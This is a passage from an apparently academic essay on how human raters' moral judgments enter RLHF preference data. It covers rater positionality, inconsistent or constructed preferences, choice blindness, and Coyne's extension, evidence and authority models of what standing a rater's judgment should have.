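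The percentages are also rough. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on Reddit posts that trained people had classified, it found only 20% of the posts about purity, and only 31% of the posts it labelled as purity were about purity. It did better on care but still missed more than half. It also tagged a comment as a purity judgment for mentioning "some nudity", which might only have described the picture. The comments themselves are more convincing than the percentages. One participant, who called a sexualised picture of a secretary disgusting and asked "Why is it sexual?!", was clearly objecting on moral grounds.

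### Fairness and the rater's own position

Scheuerman's fieldwork found that workers' positionality affected their labels, often without their noticing. *Label from Somewhere* tried to make people notice this by having its 30 participants, also from Prolific, first name their ethnicity, gender and ability, then note how each had helped or hindered them in areas such as work and education. Next they rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a job and one for skincare products. The job, assisting a "male-dominated executive team", required native English and impeccable grooming, and the advertisement especially encouraged women to apply.

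After rating each text, participants reread it and highlighted the passages that seemed fair or unfair. They tagged each passage with the parts of their identity that had shaped their view, and briefly explained the connection. The tags included class, age, religion and native language, and people could add their own. Five participants later gave interviews of about an hour.

One participant, a Black woman, tagged gender for the job advertisement because the mention of male executives gave it "a slightly misogynistic vibe". She tagged ethnicity for the skincare advertisement because she thought the text treated non-white skin as inferior. A dataset that recorded only her race and gender would not show which had mattered in each case.

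A non-binary participant objected that the job advertisement added to the pressure society already puts on women and people who present as women. The participant added two tags of their own, for being a feminist and for being assigned female at birth. A standard demographic form would not have recorded their feminism, because it is a political commitment.

Other participants had trouble fitting their reasons into the tags. One wrote that people on low incomes might feel excluded by luxury products, and that beauty ideals weigh more heavily on women. She tagged only gender, although the list included class. The researchers suggest that she chose a familiar category. The wording of the question may also have contributed, since it asked about her own identity, and she could recognise that luxury products exclude poor people without being poor herself.

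Some people highlighted a passage without saying whether they approved of it. One interviewee marked a line encouraging women to apply and thought it was obviously good. Another, a man, said he could easily imagine being upset if an employer accepted only women. If both had highlighted that line and tagged gender, they would have seemed to agree.

The participant who wrote about luxury products at first rated the job advertisement "very fair". On rereading it, she noticed that requiring native English could exclude fluent bilingual applicants. *Label from Somewhere* presents this as a case of reflection changing someone's view, but she might have noticed the problem just because she was reading the text a second time. No comparison group reread the advertisements without the questions about identity, so the study can't separate the two explanations.

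Participants also commented on the word "exclusive" and on a promise of "flawless fairness", which in skincare usually means pale skin. Neither appears in the skincare advertisement printed in the appendix. Participants probably saw a different version, so readers can't check these comments against the text.

Reflection was demanding for the participants. One White interviewee felt guilty about her privilege, and another participant revisited painful childhood memories. Some gave minimal answers, such as "Women". The researchers also acknowledge some "performative engagement", meaning that participants may have feigned the kind of reflection they thought the researchers wanted.

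Participants also took a long time, averaging 32 minutes, or 16 minutes per text. That is roughly fifty times the 19 seconds or so that the Indian moderators had per item. At the study's rate of £9 an hour, each judgment cost £2.40, so a client might pay for this on a few hundred difficult items but is unlikely to pay for it on a million.

### Responses that may not be preferences

Both studies assume that people have a view to explain, an assumption that Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question in *Position*. They draw on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri and colleagues call a response a non-attitude if the person has no opinion and answers only because the task requires it.

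A constructed preference is one that a rater forms on the spot from whatever seems important at that moment. The rater may care about the issue, but different wording could bring a different consideration to mind and change the rating. A measurement artefact comes from a failure in the task, for example when a rater misreads an answer or misunderstands what to score.

Ghafouri and colleagues reanalysed two public datasets to look for such responses. In one of them, PRISM, people scored chatbot answers. The researchers found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same answer to the same message differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a real but unsettled view.

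| Type of response | What the person rated | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | An answer that merely repeated the user's question | 47 and 1 |

The person who rated the answer about Kanye West could reasonably have found it balanced one time and evasive the other. A rater with a settled view about whether chatbots should stay neutral would probably have scored it more consistently.

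These cases don't show that people lack moral preferences. All 25 non-attitudes concerned greetings, thanks or factual questions. Only four of the 44 cases involved ethical or political content, and the researchers classified three of those as constructed preferences and the other as the unsettled view. They identified non-attitudes partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content, so they were unlikely to find a non-attitude on a moral question.

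In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful requests to an AI would be. Ghafouri and colleagues compared three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent. A person's two scores for a pair were within 15 points 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to one about maximising power by adjusting boron while suppressing automatic shutdown. The researchers attribute this difference to wording, but the rater may not have known that boron slows the reaction, and may have taken the second request for a question about efficiency. An interviewer could have found out by asking the rater what they thought the request meant.

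Repeating items can also separate raters who have no view from raters who firmly disagree with each other. Suppose two raters have no view about whether the user should lend money to the cousin and choose at random, so each picks the refusal half the time. Two other raters have firm and opposite views, so one picks the refusal 90% of the time and the other 10%. Both pairs pick the refusal half the time overall, so a reward model trained on either pair's labels would give the two answers equal scores. But if the researchers repeated the comparison, each undecided rater would give the same answer twice only 50% of the time, while each firm rater would do so 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

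Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items to check raters' consistency would add $250 to a $5,000 project. But repetition can't detect raters who interpret a question differently from each other if each is consistent. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both will pass. The researchers recommend interviews, among other methods, to find such differences.

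### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms flipped the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points. Their appendix supports a weaker conclusion, because the 13.2 points are the difference between the mean ratings of the more and less consistent halves of the annotators. If the halves rated equal numbers of prompts, removing the less consistent one would move the overall mean by half as much, or 6.6 points.

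The flipped verdicts come from a simulation that repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and took a majority vote. According to the appendix, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when the panels came only from the more consistent half of annotators, and on 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. Removing half the annotators at random would probably also change some verdicts, especially where the vote was close. The researchers don't report that comparison, so it is unclear how many of the 17 changes were due to inconsistency.

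Their measure of inconsistency is also questionable for moral judgments. It uses a person's scores on different prompts about the same theme, such as privacy, rather than on repeated items. It divides the variance of those scores by the variance expected in a random selection of that person's scores. A ratio near 1 supposedly means that the person has weak views on the theme or none.

Suppose an annotator scores five privacy prompts 5, 10, 15, 60 and 85, with the last two higher because they ask for a stranger's medical records and home address. Her scores have a mean of 35 and a variance of 1,010. If random sets of her scores have a variance of about 1,000, the ratio of the two variances is 1.01, and she appears to be answering at random even though she has drawn sensible distinctions. A colleague who scores all five prompts 80 has a ratio of 0 and appears perfectly consistent, but may have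 reacted to the word "privacy".

This could also partly explain the study's finding that consistent annotators rated content as more harmful. Somebody who gives a high score to everything on a sensitive theme will look both strict and consistent. A client who removed "inconsistent" annotators might then lose some who were considering each case separately. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether such filtering would improve a trained model.

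The researchers make a stronger case against blaming a few bad workers for the inconsistency. Age, politics, education and the importance of religion explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency, which depended more on the theme than on the person. They also say that inconsistencies remained among people who had passed attention checks. But their statistical model didn't include how long people had been working or how tired they were.

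### Reasons given on request

A rater who gives a clear reason may have invented it when the researcher asked. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people on Prolific chose the better of two AI answers. In 200 trials, the researchers secretly swapped the choice before asking about it. Some participants didn't notice and justified an answer they had rejected, an effect known as choice blindness. But some who didn't report the swap gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so a stated reason can reflect part of the real one even when the rater doesn't notice that the choice was changed.

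Fieldworkers face the same difficulty, and they usually ask about decisions after a much longer delay. If an interviewer asked the Indian moderator who deleted highlighted words what was harmful about a post, she might come up with a moral objection that had never occurred to her at work. Asking "How did you decide?" would be safer, because she could answer that the word was highlighted in yellow.

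An interviewer can also test a reason by changing the fact it depends on. If a moderator says she removed a photograph of a fight because a child was watching, the interviewer could show her a similar photograph without the child. If she would remove that one too, the child was probably not the deciding factor. Researchers could also ask only half of a group to explain their labels. If that half labelled the items differently from the rest, being asked for reasons had affected their judgments.

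Inconsistency is just as easy to misread. A rater who advises against the loan at nine in the morning and in favour of it at five in the afternoon may be tired rather than undecided. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful conditions could push many raters' choices in the same direction, for example towards answers that offer immediate emotional comfort. They have not yet tested this, and most of the evidence of strain comes from moderation and safety labelling, not from comparing chatbot answers.

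Their arithmetic shows why using more raters wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose raters make 20% of their comparisons under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer from 50% to 65%. The overall rate is then 53%, however many people take part, and the reward model scores the comforting answer higher by ln(0.53 / 0.47), or about 0.12. Repeating the items might not reveal this, because a rater who is exhausted both times could give the same answer twice and seem firmly convinced.

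Raters can also change their minds because they have learned something. One practitioner told Harvey and colleagues that people's understanding of what they are labelling changes as they work. A fieldworker sitting beside a rater could record the time, the items the rater has just seen and any new instruction from the team leader. These notes could help distinguish tiredness from learning, which is much harder to do from the PRISM and PluriHarms scores alone.

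Like the online raters in Ali and colleagues' experiment, the people in these studies had no vendor or auditor to satisfy. The participants in *Just a strange pic* could also stop at any time, take up to 30 minutes of breaks and leave the comment box empty. They had little reason to hide a moral objection, whereas an annotator in Buenos Aires who expected the client to overrule her might not bother to form one. But a moderator who has seen thousands of violent posts may have thought harder about where to draw the line than a participant who sees 50 pictures.

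Researchers could compare the two settings by recruiting former vendor employees and showing them public posts, so that no one had to reveal a client's material. Each person would label the posts once as their old employer would have wanted and once by their own standards, with the order varied between people. If a former moderator removed 30 of 100 posts by her employer's standards and 45 by her own, she would have shown that she could apply a rule she didn't agree with. Her employer-standard labels would still depend on her memory of the job, and she would have made them without a quota or a bonus at stake.

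## What standing a rater's moral judgment should have

If a former moderator labels posts for a developer once by her old employer's standards and once by her own, fieldwork can't determine which set of labels the developer should train on. That depends on what the developer wanted from her. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Steve Coyne, 2026) describes three roles a rater might have. In the extension model, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers don't have time to decide. In the evidence model, they give the designers information, such as whether an answer is harmful or what a community finds offensive. In the authority model, they help decide how the system should behave, as representatives of a wider public.

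Developers seldom tell raters whose standards to apply. OpenAI told its InstructGPT raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a rater could interpret these words according to the company's policy, the community's standards or her own opinion. If raters interpret them differently, they are answering different questions, which may partly explain why they so often disagree.

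### An invented case: refusing an elder

In this invented case, a 74-year-old man tells a chatbot that he is a grandfather and asks it to write a letter in his doctor's name. Answer A reads, in full, "No, I can't write that." Answer B greets him, thanks him for asking, and refuses in its third sentence. The guidelines tell raters to prefer the more direct answer, and the client's reference answer is A. A rater in Nairobi chooses B and marks A as disrespectful because her parents taught her never to speak to an elder that way.

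### Applying the designers' judgment

Under extension, a developer should hire people who are likely to judge as its designers would, so OpenAI's agreement tests made sense for this purpose. In its guidelines, the developer should ask raters something like "Which best fits company policy?" and include worked examples. An error is a label the designers would not have chosen. The designers can treat disagreement as noise and keep the majority's label, and Coyne sees no reason for them to defer to a rater they think is wrong.

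The Nairobi rater has probably made an error by this standard, but the guideline alone doesn't prove it. The designers may have written it to stop the chatbot from lecturing people, without thinking about elders. If they would prefer B once they saw the old man's message, the rater judged the case as they would have, and the reference answer is wrong. She would need a way to show them the case, which moderators in Manila usually lacked. If the designers also want the chatbot to seem polite by Kenyan standards, they should hire people who know those standards, even if those people would disagree with them about most other things.

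Better guidelines would reduce such doubts but not remove them. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes every preference decision as interpretation, since a principle such as avoiding harm doesn't specify how to weigh it against another in a borderline case. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) estimated how often principles conflict. They had GPT-4o judge which of two answers each principle favoured, using the 21 starting principles from the experiment with a public constitution. In 15% to 20% of pairs, at least two principles favoured different answers. When the principles did not conflict and at least one favoured an answer, Anthropic's raters chose the other answer 28.9% of the time.

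Buyl and colleagues call those choices arbitrary. That seems harsh, because the raters worked before anybody had compiled the list of principles, and GPT-4o may have misread some of them. The paper's comparison with judges is more useful. Judges also weigh conflicting principles, but they explain their decisions, and their precedents develop slowly enough for others to correct them. A preference label doesn't include the rater's reasons, and training can spread its effect through millions of conversations.

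### Informing the designers

Suppose the developer instead wants to know whether older Kenyans would find answer A disrespectful. It could hire people who know that community well, or draw a representative sample from it. In the guidelines, it should ask about the community's view and leave out the preference for directness. A reference answer written by the designers would be useless, and so would an agreement score, because the community may be divided. If 65 of 100 older Kenyans find answer A disrespectful, the developer should record 65%, because simply labeling the answer "disrespectful" would hide the disagreement.

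Whether a rater's answer is wrong depends on what the developer asked. The Nairobi rater is too young to belong to the sample of older Kenyans, so she could only predict its views. If she predicted that most of them would mind, and only 30% do, she was wrong. Someone in the sample who reported that she minded could be wrong only if she was careless or dishonest.

The developer might also want to know whether answer A really is disrespectful, whatever most people think. Coyne allows for using raters' judgments as evidence of this too, though doing so means assuming that moral questions have answers independent of anyone's opinion. In that case, the developer should hire people with relevant experience or good moral judgment, ask them what they think given what they know, and treat agreement among them as a good sign. A rater makes an error by holding a false moral belief, and the developer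 has no reference to check that belief against.

Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem explains why agreement among raters would help. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of 11 raters will be right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, perhaps because they grew up with the same prejudice, the majority of 101 will be right about 2% of the time, even though the raters would agree with each other just as much.

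### Deciding for a wider public

In the authority model, a rater's choice counts because of who she is, even if she is no more likely than the designers to be right. Coyne thinks a lone rater has no such standing. A group can gain it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed to let them decide. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature".

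The guidelines should tell members what their decision will do, for example by asking whether the system should be able to give this answer at all. A fair procedure, usually a vote, should settle disagreements. The group isn't trying to match a standard, so reference answers and agreement scores have no place. Being outvoted doesn't make a member's label an error. It would be an error only if she had, for example, misread the answers or judged their spelling instead of their manners.

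In the invented case, the developer might draw 500 people at random. It would first have to decide whether to draw from Kenya, the chatbot's users or everybody the chatbot could affect. If 290 of the 500 vote for B, the developer has a reason to train the chatbot towards B, even if its designers still prefer A. The Nairobi rater would have one vote, and only if she were drawn.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that some ratings reflect no settled view. This matters less if ratings are treated as votes than if they are treated as evidence. Designers learn nothing about Kenya from a random answer, but legislators often vote on questions they had not considered before. However, legislators usually hear arguments first, and a rater with a few minutes per comparison does not.

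Coyne argues that raters can have authority over the people who hire them and write their instructions, just as governments create independent agencies and then keep their distance. The comparison shows that such an arrangement is possible, but an agency usually has some legal protection from the government that created it. The workers in the earlier sections could lose pay or work for disagreeing, and nothing would stop a developer from discarding a vote it disliked. Coyne's own example of the authority model is jury learning, a method that lets a developer choose which groups' labels determine a prediction and in what proportions, though a court would not let one of the parties pick the jury this way.

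Developers can't combine authority with extension, because choosing and correcting raters for agreement removes the independence that authority requires. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. People accept a jury's verdict, for example, partly because juries tend to find the truth and partly because the jurors were ordinary citizens picked by lot. Coyne also warns against claiming one role for raters while giving them another. A company could advertise that Kenyans had shaped its chatbot's manners while an auditor in California reversed their labels. The company would then seem to share responsibility for the result while keeping control of it.

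### Separate pipelines for different qualities

Coyne recommends a separate pipeline for each quality, with its own raters, instructions, checks and way of combining labels. Extension would suit style, because a company has a legitimate interest in how its chatbot talks. Raters would provide evidence of the community's standards when judging offensiveness, and of the facts when judging drug doses. A representative group would decide whether a chatbot should take a stance on political controversies.

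The main argument for this is that no single way of hiring and checking raters suits all these qualities. Agreement tests like OpenAI's may suit tone, but for offensiveness they would screen out people the developer needs to hear from, and no method of combining the labels afterwards can recover those people's judgments. Even helpfulness combines correctness, coherence, complexity and length. Coyne also cites research in which ratings of separate aspects worked better than one overall rating.

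In the invented case, one group could score the answers for directness and a sample of older Kenyans for respect. Suppose A gets 0.9 for directness and 0.3 for respect, while B gets 0.5 and 0.8. If directness has a weight of w and respect a weight of 1 − w, A's total is 0.3 + 0.6w and B's is 0.8 − 0.3w. A wins only if w is above 5/9, or about 0.56. So whoever sets w decides how the chatbot talks to older Kenyans, even though they supplied the respect scores.

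Coyne admits that the proposal doesn't settle how to weight qualities against each other. That is no reason to prefer a single pipeline, which also weights them, but in a way nobody can see. Coyne adds that developers can ask which of the three models should govern the weights. But somebody still has to choose the model, and for now the developer does.

The weights would often matter, because an answer can be good in one respect and bad in another. Of the responses that Ali and colleagues' participants rated as emotionally aware, they also rated 20.8% as toxic and 33.5% as stereotypically biased. Separate scores would at least reveal these mixed cases. But they require more raters and more computing, and Coyne accepts that at some point another pipeline would not be worth the extra resources.

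Deciding which pipeline an item belongs in is harder. Coyne lets designers choose between an excited and a neutral tone, but treats whether a tone is "culturally appropriate" as a question about the community. The blunt refusal raises both questions. The Nairobi rater's objection would be treated as an error if the company classified the item under style, but as evidence if it classified the item under offensiveness. The company could therefore decide how much her judgment counts before she had read either answer.

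### "Alignment" as an empty term

Before a developer can assign a quality to a pipeline, somebody has to define that quality. In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) argue that "alignment" has no fixed meaning. They borrow the term "empty signifier" from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau, who used it for words that many groups can rally behind because each group supplies its own meaning. Few people object to aligning AI with human values, but a developer who wants data has to write instructions and hire raters, which means choosing which values count and who interprets them.

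Kirk and colleagues mention a study that asked people how much an edit had improved a response "in terms of alignment with human values", without defining the phrase. A rater in Nairobi could reasonably think of respect for elders, while a rater in Toronto might think of plain speaking. Both could answer honestly, but the average of their answers would not measure either value.

Developers differ in how closely they define the terms their raters apply. Google defined safety, a goal for its LaMDA chatbot, in detail from its own AI principles, whereas Anthropic let its raters interpret its terms. Kirk and colleagues do not say which approach is right, but they warn that the open one can hide power more effectively. The opinions of a few American crowdworkers can be mistaken for those of people in general, while a strict rule is clearly the company's own.

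"Empty" is an exaggeration in extreme cases. Kirk and colleagues concede that raters probably know without instructions that a chatbot shouldn't seek to harm people. Their argument is strongest for cases like the blunt refusal, where a definition is only a start. Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues argue in *Nothing Comes Without Its World* that people who share a value may interpret it differently, and that how they act on it and how highly they rank it depend on the situation. The Nairobi rater might insist on courtesy towards a stranger of 74 and still enjoy a rude joke with her own grandfather. Another rater could not tell from the instruction "Be respectful" which of these situations the old man's message resembled.

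### What hiring a more varied group can add

Even though raters have to interpret their instructions, hiring a more varied group may not bring more values into a dataset, because detailed guidelines can remove the differences between raters. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.20 in the group asked for their personal feelings, 0.15 in the group given a short definition of hate speech, and 0.78 in the group given detailed guidelines. Most of the disagreement in the first group would not have appeared in a dataset made under the detailed guidelines.

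Hiring people for their experience may also not be enough if the task gives them no reason to use it. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) had 104 people in the United States and Canada judge ambiguous posts about immigration, religion and gender. Half had direct experience of the topic, such as having migrated. This half considered the posts more relevant to themselves than the others did, but the two groups' harm ratings did not differ detectably.

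The researchers also had some participants talk to a chatbot about their own experience before rating the posts, whether or not they had been recruited for that experience. These participants gave higher harm ratings than those who went straight to the posts (3.12 against 2.78 on a five-point scale) and agreed with each other less. A client that used agreement to measure quality would have concluded that the conversations made the labels worse. The study was small, and the effect is probably smaller on ordinary posts because the researchers wrote these ones to divide people.

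Raters are also limited by the answers they see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and tested 21 models. The people varied widely in the values they preferred, but the models' answers in English matched only 41% of their preferences. When a model produced four answers in the usual way, the set included one that expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking for four answers that represented diverse values raised this to 60%. A devout rater who has to choose between two secular answers to a grieving user can't show that she would have preferred one that mentioned faith. Likewise, the Nairobi rater could not have chosen a courteous answer if both had refused the old man in one curt sentence.

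Even if her judgment holds up after all this, it is still one woman's judgment. A vendor hired her because she could do the work, and no Kenyan or fellow believer chose her to speak for them. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, reanalysed eight datasets and found that knowing a rater's cultural zone reduced the unexplained differences between raters by only about 5% on average. The zones are also very broad. "Latin America" includes both Guatemala and the Philippines, so a rater from Manila could count towards a quota that a developer meant for Guatemalans.

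Still, some variety among raters is better than none. Saakyan and colleagues also estimate that without adequate cultural representation, developers would probably label about 10% of the items as safe even though people from some cultural background would judge them unsafe. This fits with the 5% figure, because a group can resemble everyone else on most items and differ sharply on a few. Röttger and colleagues recommend varied annotators even for projects with strict guidelines, since no guidelines cover every case.

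How far this reply succeeds depends on the rater's role. A handful of varied raters can notice harms that everyone else has missed, but they can't decide for a public they don't represent or measure how many older Kenyans dislike a curt refusal. Suppose one person in 20 would recognise that a certain phrase insults elders. A random group of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one such person (1 − 0.95^20), and a group of 60 has a 95% chance. If the developer then takes a majority vote in the group of 20, that person will probably lose 19 to 1, and the developer will have gained nothing by hiring her. A developer that wants variety for this reason should send an item to people who know the community concerned even if only one rater makes a reasoned objection.
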